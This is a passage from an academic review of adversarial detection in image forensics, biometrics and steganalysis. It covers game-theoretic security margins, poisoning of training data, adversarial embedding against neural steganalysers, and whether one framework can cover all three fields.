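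*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports longer attacks on two purifiers for images of web-shop pages. Continuing the attack to 180 steps lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for the other, so the shorter test had overstated the second purifier's robustness. When the attack could change pixels by up to 128 brightness levels, accuracy was still 30% and 35%, so a better attack may well exist.

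The fourth step can also overturn a promising result. Before Kim and colleagues settled on the median filter, they tried to recognise attacked images by cropping each image and measuring how the scores of eight detectors changed. This method had an AUC of 0.98 in the first test, but on the competition's images its false-alarm rate was 7% at high JPEG quality and 87% at low quality, because compression changed the scores in much the same way as an attack. A second method, based on distances between features, had an AUC of 1.0 in a trial with 100 images of each kind but missed every attacked image in the full test.

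Writing a new attack for each defence takes skill, but AI agents can do some of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an agent followed the steps a human attacker would take and broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. AI models have improved greatly since then, so both testers and attackers can probably automate more of this work now.

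## Using game theory to estimate who can win

A cycle of attack and repair has no natural end. In the five-round steganalysis contest run by Tang and colleagues, the apparent winner depended on who had moved last. Game theory can avoid this problem by analyzing what each side should do if it expects the other to respond as well as possible.

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, such as a rule for flagging images or a method of altering them. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Real players may never reach an equilibrium, so using one to predict their behavior can fail. The prediction is much more reliable if one player has a dominant strategy,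 which is best whatever the opponent does. A rational player will use it, and the opponent can plan accordingly.

### The source identification game

In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) analyse a game they had introduced a year earlier. A source produces a sequence of n independent symbols, such as pixel values. The normal source produces symbol i with probability P(i), and the forbidden source with probability Q(i). The defender sees one sequence and must decide whether it came from the normal source.

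The defender may count how often each symbol occurs but must ignore the order of the symbols. The false-alarm rate must not exceed 2^(−λn), where n is the sequence length and λ is a positive constant fixed in advance, so the limit is stricter for longer sequences. The attacker takes a sequence from the forbidden source and changes some of its symbols. Changing symbol i to j adds distortion d(i, j), and the average distortion per symbol must not exceed L. The payoff is the missed-detection rate, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower, so the game is zero-sum.

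The defender has a dominant strategy for long sequences. It is to accept a sequence if

D(F ‖ P) < λ − k log₂(n + 1) / n,

where F is the list of symbol frequencies in the sequence, k is the number of different symbols, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with logarithms to base 2. The last term is a correction that disappears as n grows.

This rule is dominant because the attacker never changes normal sequences and so cannot affect the false-alarm rate. The defender can therefore accept as few kinds of sequence as the false-alarm limit allows. Accepting fewer kinds never helps the attacker, whatever the attack. The defender doesn't need to know Q. The attacker's best response is to bring the frequencies as close to P as the budget permits.

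### Why the attack is a transport problem

Only the frequencies matter, so an attack can be described by a table S, in which S(i, j) is the share of all positions where the attacker changes symbol i to symbol j. The entries on the diagonal are the symbols left alone. The table has to satisfy three conditions:

- Σⱼ S(i, j) = F(i), because the attacker can only change symbols that are there.
- Σᵢ S(i, j) = F′(j), where F′ gives the frequencies after the attack.
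- Σ S(i, j) d(i, j) ≤ L, which is the distortion budget.

Mathematicians know this as a transport problem. The frequencies before and after the attack are like two ways of piling up the same amount of earth, and d(i, j) is the cost of moving one unit of earth from place i to place j. The lowest total cost of turning one pile into the other is the earth mover's distance:

EMD(Q, P) = min Σ S(i, j) d(i, j), over all tables S that turn Q into P.

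In a long sequence from the forbidden source, the frequencies are very close to Q. If the defender chooses a smaller λ, the range of accepted frequencies shrinks towards P. In the limit, the attacker has to turn Q into P, which costs EMD(Q, P) per symbol. An attacker with at least that budget wins. With a smaller budget, the defender can choose λ so that both error rates fall exponentially as the sequence gets longer. The security margin is therefore

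security margin = EMD(Q, P).

The margin is a property of the two sources, not of any one detector. A good enough detector exists below the margin, but no detector that relies on symbol frequencies can succeed above it for long sequences. An experiment with particular attacks cannot establish either result.

As an example, suppose pixels have only three brightness levels.

| Level | Forbidden source | Normal source |
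|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |

The north-west corner rule finds the plan with the smallest average change by filling the lowest level first. The attacker leaves 30% of the pixels at level 0 and raises the other 20% that started there to level 1. Level 1 then has too many pixels, so the attacker raises 20% of the pixels from level 1 to level 2. The average change, and therefore the margin, is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 levels per pixel.

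The attacker could also raise 20% of the pixels from 0 to 2. The average change would be the same, but the largest change would be two levels instead of one. Barni and Tondi prove that the north-west corner rule also minimises the largest change to any pixel, so the margin under an L∞ budget is one level in this example.

If the cost is the squared change and both sources have distributions of the same shape, such as two bell curves, the margin is

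(μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. For instance, two kinds of noise with the same mean and standard deviations of 2 and 3 brightness levels have a margin of 1. The attacker can close this gap at a PSNR of about 48 dB, which few viewers would notice.

### A worked example with two symbols

Suppose the normal source produces a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 0 otherwise, while the forbidden source produces a 1 with probability 0.5. Each changed symbol adds 1 to the total distortion. The attacker needs more 1s, so the attack with the least distortion only turns 0s into 1s, at a tenth of all positions, and the margin is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. In a typical sequence of 1,000 symbols from the forbidden source, the attacker changes 100 of the 500 zeros and ends up with 600 ones.

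Random noise that flips each symbol with probability 0.1 changes just as many symbols, but it turns about 50 zeros into ones and about 50 ones into zeros, so the sequence still has about 500 ones and the defender can still recognise it. Barni and Tondi use this comparison to show that the margin measures security rather than robustness.

With a budget of 0.05, the attacker cannot close the gap and needs some luck. The forbidden source has to produce, by chance, a sequence that the attacker can then bring up to the normal frequencies. The missed-detection rate falls roughly as 2^(−en), and the best exponent e the defender can achieve is

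e = min D(R ‖ Q), over all frequencies R with EMD(R, P) ≤ L.

Here R is any frequency from which the attacker can reach P, and the R that the forbidden source is most likely to produce determines e. Without an attack, the sequence must contain 60% ones by chance, which gives e = 0.029 bits per symbol. With a budget of 0.05, it needs only 55%, and e falls to about 0.0072. Halving the distance left to chance cuts the exponent e by about three quarters because e grows roughly with the square of that distance.

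For 1,000 symbols, these exponents correspond to missed-detection rates of about 2^(−29), or one in 500 million, without an attack and 2^(−7.2), or one in 150, with one. These order-of-magnitude estimates are optimistic for the defender because they assume a very long sequence and a λ close to zero. If the defender instead flags sequences with too few ones and fixes the false-alarm rate at 1%, a direct calculation for 1,000 symbols gives a missed-detection rate of about 0.003% without the attack and 20% with it. The defender would still win with a long enough sequence, since the same attack on 10,000 symbols would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts.

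### When both sides learn from data

Real defenders do not know P exactly, so in a second version of the game, both players know the normal source only from a training sequence. The defender tests whether the training sequence and the suspect sequence could have come from the same source. Because part of any difference between them may be due to chance in the training data, the test is more lenient, which benefits the attacker.

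The margin still stays the same if the training sequence grows in proportion to the suspect one, but the errors disappear more slowly. In the binary example with a budget of 0.05 and a training sequence as long as the suspect one, the exponent falls from 0.0072 to about 0.0037, so the defender needs a sequence about twice as long for the same reliability. Barni and Tondi add that the margin is also unchanged if the attacker and the defender have different training sequences from the same source.

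### When the attacker corrupts the training data

The margin does shrink if the attacker can tamper with the training data. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) studies an attacker who either adds fake symbols to the training sequence or replaces some of the real ones. The defender knows what share α of the final sequence may be fake, but not which symbols are. The false-alarm limit must hold for every normal source and every possible corruption.

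Suppose the training sequence contains 600 ones and 400 zeros, and the attacker adds 100 zeros. The defender now sees 600 ones among 1,100 symbols and knows that 100 of them may be fake. The normal source produces 60% ones if the fakes were zeros, but 50% if they were ones. The defender has to accept both rates to stay within the false-alarm limit, so the forbidden source passes without any change to its output. Corrupting 100 of the 1,100 symbols, or 9.1%, is therefore enough.

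Replacement is more powerful. If the attacker turns 50 of the 600 ones into zeros, the defender sees 550 ones and has to allow for 50 replacements in either direction, so the original number could have been anything from 500 to 600. Corrupting 5% is therefore enough. In both cases, half of the damage comes from the fakes and half from the defender's allowance for them.

For two binary sources that produce a 1 with probabilities p and q, the remaining margin is

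- |p − q| − α/(1 − α) if the attacker adds symbols,
- |p − q| − 2α if the attacker replaces them,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Barni and Tondi call the share at which the margin reaches zero the blinding corruption level. (For replacement in the binary case the paper prints |p − q|/4, but its own general formula gives |p − q|/2, which is the 5% in the example.)

| Corrupted share of the training data | Margin, symbols added | Margin, symbols replaced |
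|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2% | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| 4% | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 0.047 | 0 |
| 9.1% | 0 | 0 |

The blinding level depends on how different the sources are. If they have no symbols in common, the attacker has to corrupt half of the training data to reach it. The attacker in this game corrupts the data before seeing the sequence it must disguise. Tailoring the fakes to that sequence would not help in the long run, because the set of sources that the defender can't tell apart would be the same.

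The model describes an attacker who shifts the overall statistics, so it does not cover backdoors.

### A game between a sender and a steganalyst

Nobody can write down P and Q for real photographs, so the payoffs in a game about actual steganalysers have to be measured. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* reports such measurements for adversarial embedding, which uses an adjustable share of each image to fool a target network as well as to carry the message. In the game, the sender chooses one share for all images, instead of the smallest that works for each. The analyst chooses the share to use in the training images without knowing the sender's choice.

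The researchers used 10,000 greyscale photographs and messages of 0.4 bits per pixel. They trained a separate Xu-Net, a type of neural network, for each of 21 values of the adjustable share, and tested each network against all 21 values the sender could choose. The sender always attacked the same Xu-Net, which was trained on ordinary stego images. The table gives the total error for some of the combinations.

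| Sender's adjustable share | Analyst trains on 0% | Analyst trains on 5% | Analyst trains on 10% | Analyst trains on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary embedding) | 21% | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 39% | 27% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 27% | 20% | 50% |
| 75% | 59% | 38% | 2% | 0.1% |

Training a detector on the attack can make it worse at detecting ordinary stego images. A network trained on a share of 10% detects strong attacks almost perfectly but misses 97% of ordinary stego images, presumably because it has learned to recognise the traces of the attack instead of those of the message.

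The analyst wants to minimize the total error, while the sender wants only to maximize missed detections, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. But the false-alarm rate depends only on the analyst's network, so for the sender, raising missed detections is equivalent to raising the total error. The researchers could therefore solve the simpler zero-sum game, which has the same equilibria.

No pair of choices is stable. If the analyst trains on 10%, the sender should go back to ordinary embedding. The analyst should then train on ordinary stego images, after which the sender should choose a large share again. The equilibrium is mixed, meaning each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

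The researchers solved the game twice, first with shares spaced evenly at 5-point intervals and then with more of the small shares, where the error changes fastest. In the second solution, each player uses only two options:

| | Analyst's network trained on 5% (used 55% of the time) | Analyst's network trained on 6% (used 45% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses ordinary embedding (77% of the time) | 26.3% | 32.1% |
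| Sender uses a share of 90% (23% of the time) | 37.4% | 18.6% |

Both of the sender's options give an average error of about 29% against the analyst's mix, so the sender has no reason to prefer either. The same is true of the analyst's two networks against the sender's mix.

| | Evenly spaced shares | More small shares |
|---|---|---|
| Total error without adversarial embedding | 20.9% | 20.9% |
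| Total error at equilibrium | 30.8% | 29.0% |
| Missed detections at equilibrium | 42.9% | 36.3% |
| Worst case for the analyst's best single network | 37.8% | 32.1% |
| One network trained on the equilibrium mix | 20.7% | 28.8% |

When both sides play well, adversarial embedding worsens the analyst's results by 8 to 10 percentage points, much less than the attack's success against an unprepared network suggests. The analyst does 3 to 7 points better by choosing between networks at random than by relying on the safest one.

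The last row shows an approach outside the game. The analyst trains a single network on images with different shares, mixed in the equilibrium proportions, instead of switching between networks. This appears to cancel the sender's advantage completely when the shares are evenly spaced, but gains only 0.2 points when more small shares are included. A likely reason is that the second mix contains only images with shares of 5% and 6%, so the network is never trained on an attack as strong as the sender's 90%.

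Both figures also overstate how well the analyst would do, because the sender kept playing the old equilibrium instead of responding to the new network. The practical gain is therefore unproven. Modeling a response would have required training networks on a wide variety of mixtures, which the researchers thought would take too much computation.

### What the models assume

Changing the list of shares changed the equilibrium, although the images and the embedding method were the same. An equilibrium covers only the strategies on the list, so it does not apply to a sender who attacks the retrained networks or an analyst who uses a different design. The source identification game has the same limit, because its budget for changing an existing picture does not constrain a forger who generates a completely new one.

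The source identification game also assumes that symbols are independent, but neighbouring pixels are not. If symbols were independent, their order would contain no information, and a detector would lose nothing by only counting them. In photographs, much of the evidence is in the order. The sequence 01010101 has the same frequencies as a random sequence with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but its regular alternation shows that it is not random. A forger allowed more distortion than the margin can therefore match the histogram and still be caught, as with the attack on JPEG gaps. For photographs, the margin is thus the distortion needed to defeat histogram-based detectors, and other detectors may be harder to defeat.

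Treating each pair of pixels as one symbol would capture some of this structure, but a pair of 8-bit pixels can take 65,536 values. For a picture with a million pixels, or 500,000 pairs, the correction term in the defender's rule would be about 2.5 bits per symbol. This is far larger than exponents like those in the binary example, so the theory would give no useful guarantee at that length. Longer sequences would help, but a photograph has a fixed size, and pixels from different photographs do not come from one unchanging source.

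In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) relax another assumption, that the attacker leaves normal signals alone. Their attacker can alter sequences from both sources, with a separate distortion limit for each, to cause false alarms as well as missed detections. Such an attacker might want a genuine recording to look fake, for example. They again derive the conditions under which the defender can tell the sources apart, both for a fixed false-alarm limit and for a defender who weighs the two kinds of error against each other. They still assume that the sources produce independent symbols.

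In 2012, Schöttle and Böhme used game theory to work out where in an image a sender should hide a message. A sender who always uses the areas where changes are hardest to see may be easier to catch than one who picks positions at random, because an analyst who knows this habit can look there. The sender's best strategy is therefore to mix the two approaches. This solution also depends on simplifying assumptions. Where no formal solution is available, researchers can simulate the game, as in min-max embedding, which Chaumont traces back to 2011.

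*Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Omego, Rahman and Nebel, 2024) criticises earlier steganography games for assuming independent symbols and for going no further than detection rates. In its game, a company decides whether to hide its messages, and a spy decides whether to look for them. The payoffs are in money and include the costs of hiding, searching and a leak. The success rates come from tests of neural steganalysers on real images. The equilibrium gives an expected loss, which a company can compare with the price of a defence. The game relies on estimates of costs and detection rates instead of the independence assumption, and the detection rates hold only for the hiding methods and detectors tested.

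## Whether one framework covers all three fields

The source identification game models a photograph, a fingerprint or a stego image as a sequence of symbols from one of two sources. Several researchers hope this kind of abstraction can support a single theory of adversarial detection. Their proposals start from different features the fields share: the decision, a statistical distance, or the attacker.

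### Three proposals

Barni argued in 2012 that researchers in watermarking, forensics, biometrics and spam filtering kept reinventing the same solutions and often lacked a proper definition of security. He started from yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a particular camera took a picture, whether a fingerprint belongs to a particular person, or whether an image is a cover or a stego image. In each case the detector accepts some region of all possible signals as normal, and the attacker looks for the easiest way to move a signal across the region's border. Barni and Perez Gonzalez called their 2013 version a first attempt at a unified framework. It covers media forensics, watermarking, biometric spoofing and machine learning, and uses game theory to model a defender who expects an attack.

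Böhme and Kirchner compare forgers with steganographers and with pirates who erase watermarks, but their comparison does not include biometrics. A forger and a steganographer both hide the fact that an image has moved from one class to another, and the forgery's new meaning corresponds to the hidden message. A forger and a pirate both remove a telltale signal while keeping the picture, although nobody put the forensic trace there on purpose. The same Kullback–Leibler limit applies to detectors of forgeries and of stego images. If the divergence is 0.1 bits, a detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least 2^(−0.1), or 93%, of the forgeries or stego images it is meant to catch.

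Biggio and colleagues apply the general description of an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability to biometric systems, and Russu, a co-author, sets out the result in detail. Earlier reviews sorted attacks by the component they hit, from the sensor to the final decision. The new scheme sorts them into evasion (passing as a user), poisoning (corrupting templates) and privacy attacks (extracting templates). For example, holding a fake finger to the sensor and replaying a stolen fingerprint image behind it are attacks on different components, but both are attempts at evasion.

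This way of thinking also led to new attacks, including the gradual takeover of a face template. In another attack, the attacker collects several photographs of the victim and computes the image with the highest average similarity to all of them. In Russu's example, three photographs scored between 0.46 and 0.56 with the face matcher, and the computed image scored 0.63. The example shows how solving a general optimisation problem can produce a better fake, though it covers only one victim and an old recognition method.

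### The three fields in one table

| | Image forensics | Biometric recognition | Steganalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal class | Authentic image | The claimed person, live at the sensor | Cover image |
| Forbidden class | Forged or generated image | An impostor, with or without a fake | Stego image |
| What the attacker must preserve | The forgery's new meaning | A match with the chosen user | The message |
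| What may change | Details that viewers will not notice or miss | Almost anything the sensor and any guard will accept | The choice of cover, and the values the code can alter |
| Feedback available | Scores from public tools, or none | Accept or reject, sometimes a score, for a limited number of attempts | Usually none |
| Cost of a missed detection | A court or newspaper relies on a fake | An impostor enters a country or an account | Secrets leave unnoticed |
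| Cost of a false alarm | Genuine evidence loses its value | A traveller or customer has to wait | An innocent sender comes under suspicion |

All three fields fit the framework, but some of the rows contain very different things, such as the row for the changes an attacker may make. A steganographer can switch to another cover because the picture is only a container, but a forger who needs a false picture of a particular meeting can't use a picture of something else. The forger's limit is also hard to measure, because it concerns the picture's meaning and not its pixels.

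For an impostor there may be no such limit, because a mask or an artificial template doesn't have to stay close to an original image. Distortion can still matter in biometrics if it stops the system from recognising the face. *Deep learning security and biometric-based authentication* (Barni, 2021) describes an attack by Barni and two colleagues on a face recognition system with a spoof detector. They altered a digital picture of the victim and showed it to the camera on a screen. The alteration had to survive being displayed and filmed, and it had to fool the spoof detector even though the camera was filming a screen. The system also had to find a face in the picture and recognise it as the victim's.

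To meet the first two conditions, the researchers looked for the change ρ to the picture I that minimises

average over T of Φ(T(I + ρ)),

where Φ is the spoof score and T is a random transformation that imitates what a screen and camera do, such as a shift in perspective, brightness, blur or colour. To meet the other two, they kept ρ small and relied on the face finder and the matcher to tolerate it. With three attempts allowed, the attack succeeded 85–98% of the time. The gradient method came from research on digital images, but the budget no longer had the same purpose. In forensics it keeps people from noticing the change, while here it mainly protected the match with one person.

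The yes-or-no decision is also a simplification. A forensic examiner who wants to know which of 50 cameras took a picture has 50 possible answers, and may be unable to choose any of them. Böhme and Kirchner allow for this with a rule that returns "undecidable" when the most probable class is not probable enough, or not clearly more probable than the second. A border gate can refer a doubtful case to an officer, but someone must still decide whether the traveller may pass. For the attacker, the problem does reduce to two classes: signals that serve the attacker's purpose if accepted as genuine, and attacked signals.

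### The same rule with different costs

If both distributions were known, decision theory would give all three fields the same rule for setting a threshold. With π as the share of forbidden signals, the detector should flag a signal when

likelihood ratio > (1 − π)/π × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed detection).

The figures below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the setting.

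| Setting | Share forbidden | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed detection | Ratio needed to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border gate | 1 in 10,000 | €5 | €50,000 | 1 |
| Disputed photograph in court | 1 in 2 | €100,000 | €10,000 | 10 |
| Monitoring of a company's messages | 1 in 1,000,000 | €100 | €100,000 | 1,000 |

A detector that suits the border gate would therefore raise far too many false alarms in the other two settings. For courts, there is also no agreement on how heavily to weigh a wrongful conviction.

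The rule also needs likelihoods that nobody has. Böhme and Kirchner point out that good forgeries are even harder to sample than authentic images, because each one takes skilled manual work and depends on the original picture. Generative tools have since made some kinds of forgery easy to produce, but the fields still differ in how hard it is to collect examples of the forbidden class. A steganalyst who knows the hiding method can make 100,000 stego images overnight, while a biometrics laboratory would struggle to obtain 100,000 silicone masks.

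### A shared vocabulary

People who call for a common framework may mean a shared vocabulary, methods that work in more than one field, or mathematical guarantees that hold in all of them. There is good evidence for a shared vocabulary, since terms such as goal, knowledge, poisoning and adaptive attack describe real attacks in each field. These terms also make the fields' separate histories easier to compare. Biggio and Roli, for example, note that Matsumoto and colleagues deceived fingerprint readers with fingers made of plastic-like materials before the first attacks on spam filters were published. A common vocabulary can also reveal gaps, such as the lack of work on poisoning steganalysers.

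A tester may mistakenly treat a general checklist as complete. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) restricts its framework to attackers who manipulate the data a system processes, and excludes attacks on physical infrastructure such as sensors. The framework therefore covers a printed face held up to a camera but not sabotage of the camera, although a bank would want to test for both.

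### Methods that transfer

Some methods carry over from one field to another. Barni and Tondi found that earlier solutions to two separate problems, hiding traces in an image's histogram and perfect steganography, were special cases of the transport problem behind the security margin. A forger who wants an authentic-looking histogram can take a list of pixel values with that histogram and assign them to the forgery's pixels in order, from darkest to brightest. A steganographer can use the cover's own values as the list and let the message determine their order. Four pixels with the values 10, 10, 11 and 12 can be arranged in 12 ways, enough to encode about 3.6 bits without changing the histogram. An analyst who looks at neighbouring pixels may still detect either method.

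Defences have also moved between fields. *Fraternal Twins* (2017), an early account of the experiments by Quiring, Arp and Rieck, applied watermarking defences to classifiers and classifier defences to watermarking, and Schöttle and colleagues used steganalysis to find adversarial examples. But in both cases, a better-informed attacker could get around at least some of the borrowed defences.

Another candidate is a detector that looks for attackers instead of forbidden signals. *Adversarial Signal Processing* (Pérez González, 2016) explains that systems designed for an adversary tend to be very conservative, so they perform badly when there isn't one. A second detector could watch the queries and tighten the system only when they look malicious. *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2017) studies such a detector for attackers who query points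 along a line to find the decision boundary, and considers how an attacker who knows about the detector might respond. Because the method examines queries, it could in principle protect a face matcher, a watermark reader or an online forensic tool, but it wouldn't help a steganalyst whose opponent never sends a query.

A recent test of watermarks shows how attacks transfer. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compares a classic method, Broken-Arrows from 2008, with two neural ones, Videoseal and TrustMark. Gesny and Giboulot marked 200 photographs, scaled every watermark to the same strength (42 dB) and set the false-alarm rate to one in a million. The attacker tried to erase the mark.

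| Attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge | Erased the neural marks at about 60 dB, but Broken-Arrows only at about 40 dB |
| 2,000 yes-or-no queries | Needed nearly 15 dB more distortion for Broken-Arrows |
| No access, guided by a substitute score | Broken-Arrows safest at 35 dB or above, Videoseal safer at higher distortion |
| No access and no feedback | All three marks survived until quality fell to 30 dB or below |

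A gap of 20 dB means the attacker had to change the pixels about ten times as much. The full-knowledge test was even biased against Broken-Arrows, because the attacker had its secret key and could calculate the best possible attack. The attack on the neural methods used a gradient search, which may not have found the smallest change needed.

The attacks came mostly from research on classifiers, which is good evidence that attack methods transfer between fields. A method's role can change when it transfers. Others proposed purification with a diffusion model as a defence for classifiers, but here it served as an attack on watermarks. The comparison also supports the case for field-specific designs, because the neural methods had the same weaknesses as neural classifiers, and the safest method in most of the tests was one that specialists had built around a secret key.

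The study left out crops and rotations, and it used the neural methods only to detect whether a watermark was present, although their designers had optimised them to carry long messages. Watermarking is also related to forensics, biometrics and steganalysis but separate from them, so the result is indirect evidence about those fields.

### Shared guarantees

The evidence is weakest for guarantees that apply everywhere. Some theorems are general in form. In an example from Barni's 2012 talk, one source produces 90% ones and another 50%. An attacker who may change a fifth of the symbols from each source can bring both to 70%, and then no detector can tell them apart.

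Tondi and colleagues later proved a more general result about attackers of this kind, without reference to pixels or faces. If the distortion measure is a metric, meaning among other things that the distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third, only the sum of the two budgets matters. In Barni's example the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the attacker could achieve as much by using all 0.4 on one source.

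Yet squared error, on which the PSNR is based, is not a metric. Suppose the normal source always produces the value 10 and the forbidden one always produces 14. Moving only the forbidden values to 10 gives a squared error of 4² = 16 per symbol, while moving both sources to 12 gives a total of 2² + 2² = 8. The total therefore depends on how the change is divided between the two sources, and for measures of this kind the paper gives only bounds.

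All these results also assume independent symbols, which rules out real photographs, and a budget in known units, which rules out masks. In steganography, the sender has to make some changes to carry the message, so a useful measure would be how many bits can pass at a given risk, which the security margin does not provide. Barni suggested that defenders could gain ground by using statistics so complex that computing the best attack takes too long. Any guarantee based on this approach would depend on the attacker's computing power, and he listed it as an open problem.

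Watermarking comes closer to a usable guarantee. In the tests by Gesny and Giboulot, the detector measures the angle between a signal extracted from the image and a secret direction. If signals from unmarked images point equally in all directions, the false-alarm rate is the share of directions within the chosen angle of the secret one. This works because the defender chooses the secret, whereas a border agency does not choose travellers' faces and a newspaper does not choose the traces that cameras leave. Even in watermarking, the formula does not measure how many marks an attacker can erase.

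### The case for separate models

Researchers who proposed general models also make much of the case for field-specific ones. Tondi (2016), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarial Detection and Applications to Multimedia Forensics*, seeks a general theory but accepts that each field has its own peculiarities. Russu represents attacks as points in a space of measurements and notes that turning such a point into a real file or object often requires an application-specific solution. Roli and colleagues say that countermeasures often require application-specific solutions too, and they considered a general-purpose secure classifier an open problem.

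The specialists can also point out that their best tools depend on details of their own fields. The triangle test relies on how forgers copy camera fingerprints, the steganalyser for JPEGs at quality 100 relies on rounding errors, and differential morph detection relies on a trusted second picture. A model with two sources and a distortion budget would not have led anyone to these tools.

Supporters of a common framework can reply that specialists have repeatedly tested their tools only against older attacks. In Barni's view, a general theory should replace the practice of patching detectors one attack at a time. This is a strong argument for common testing rules, such as letting the attacker adapt and fixing the threshold in advance, but a much weaker one for common detectors.

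Predicting an attack's damage in advance could provide better evidence. Cakiroglu and colleagues estimated the damage to video detectors at a large budget from one test at a smaller budget. If the same calculation also worked for injected faces and gradient-based steganography, without new assumptions for each field, the case for shared quantitative methods would be much stronger. A query monitor that withstood adaptive attacks on both a face matcher and a forensic service would also support the case.

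An independent laboratory could test the specialists' position by giving the same systems to two teams, one working only from a general threat model and the other including experts from each field. If the experts only found attacks faster, the general model would still describe the attacks adequately. Testers would have good reason to keep separate models if the experts found successful attacks that the general model could not describe, or if the best defence in one field was the worst in another against equally determined attackers.
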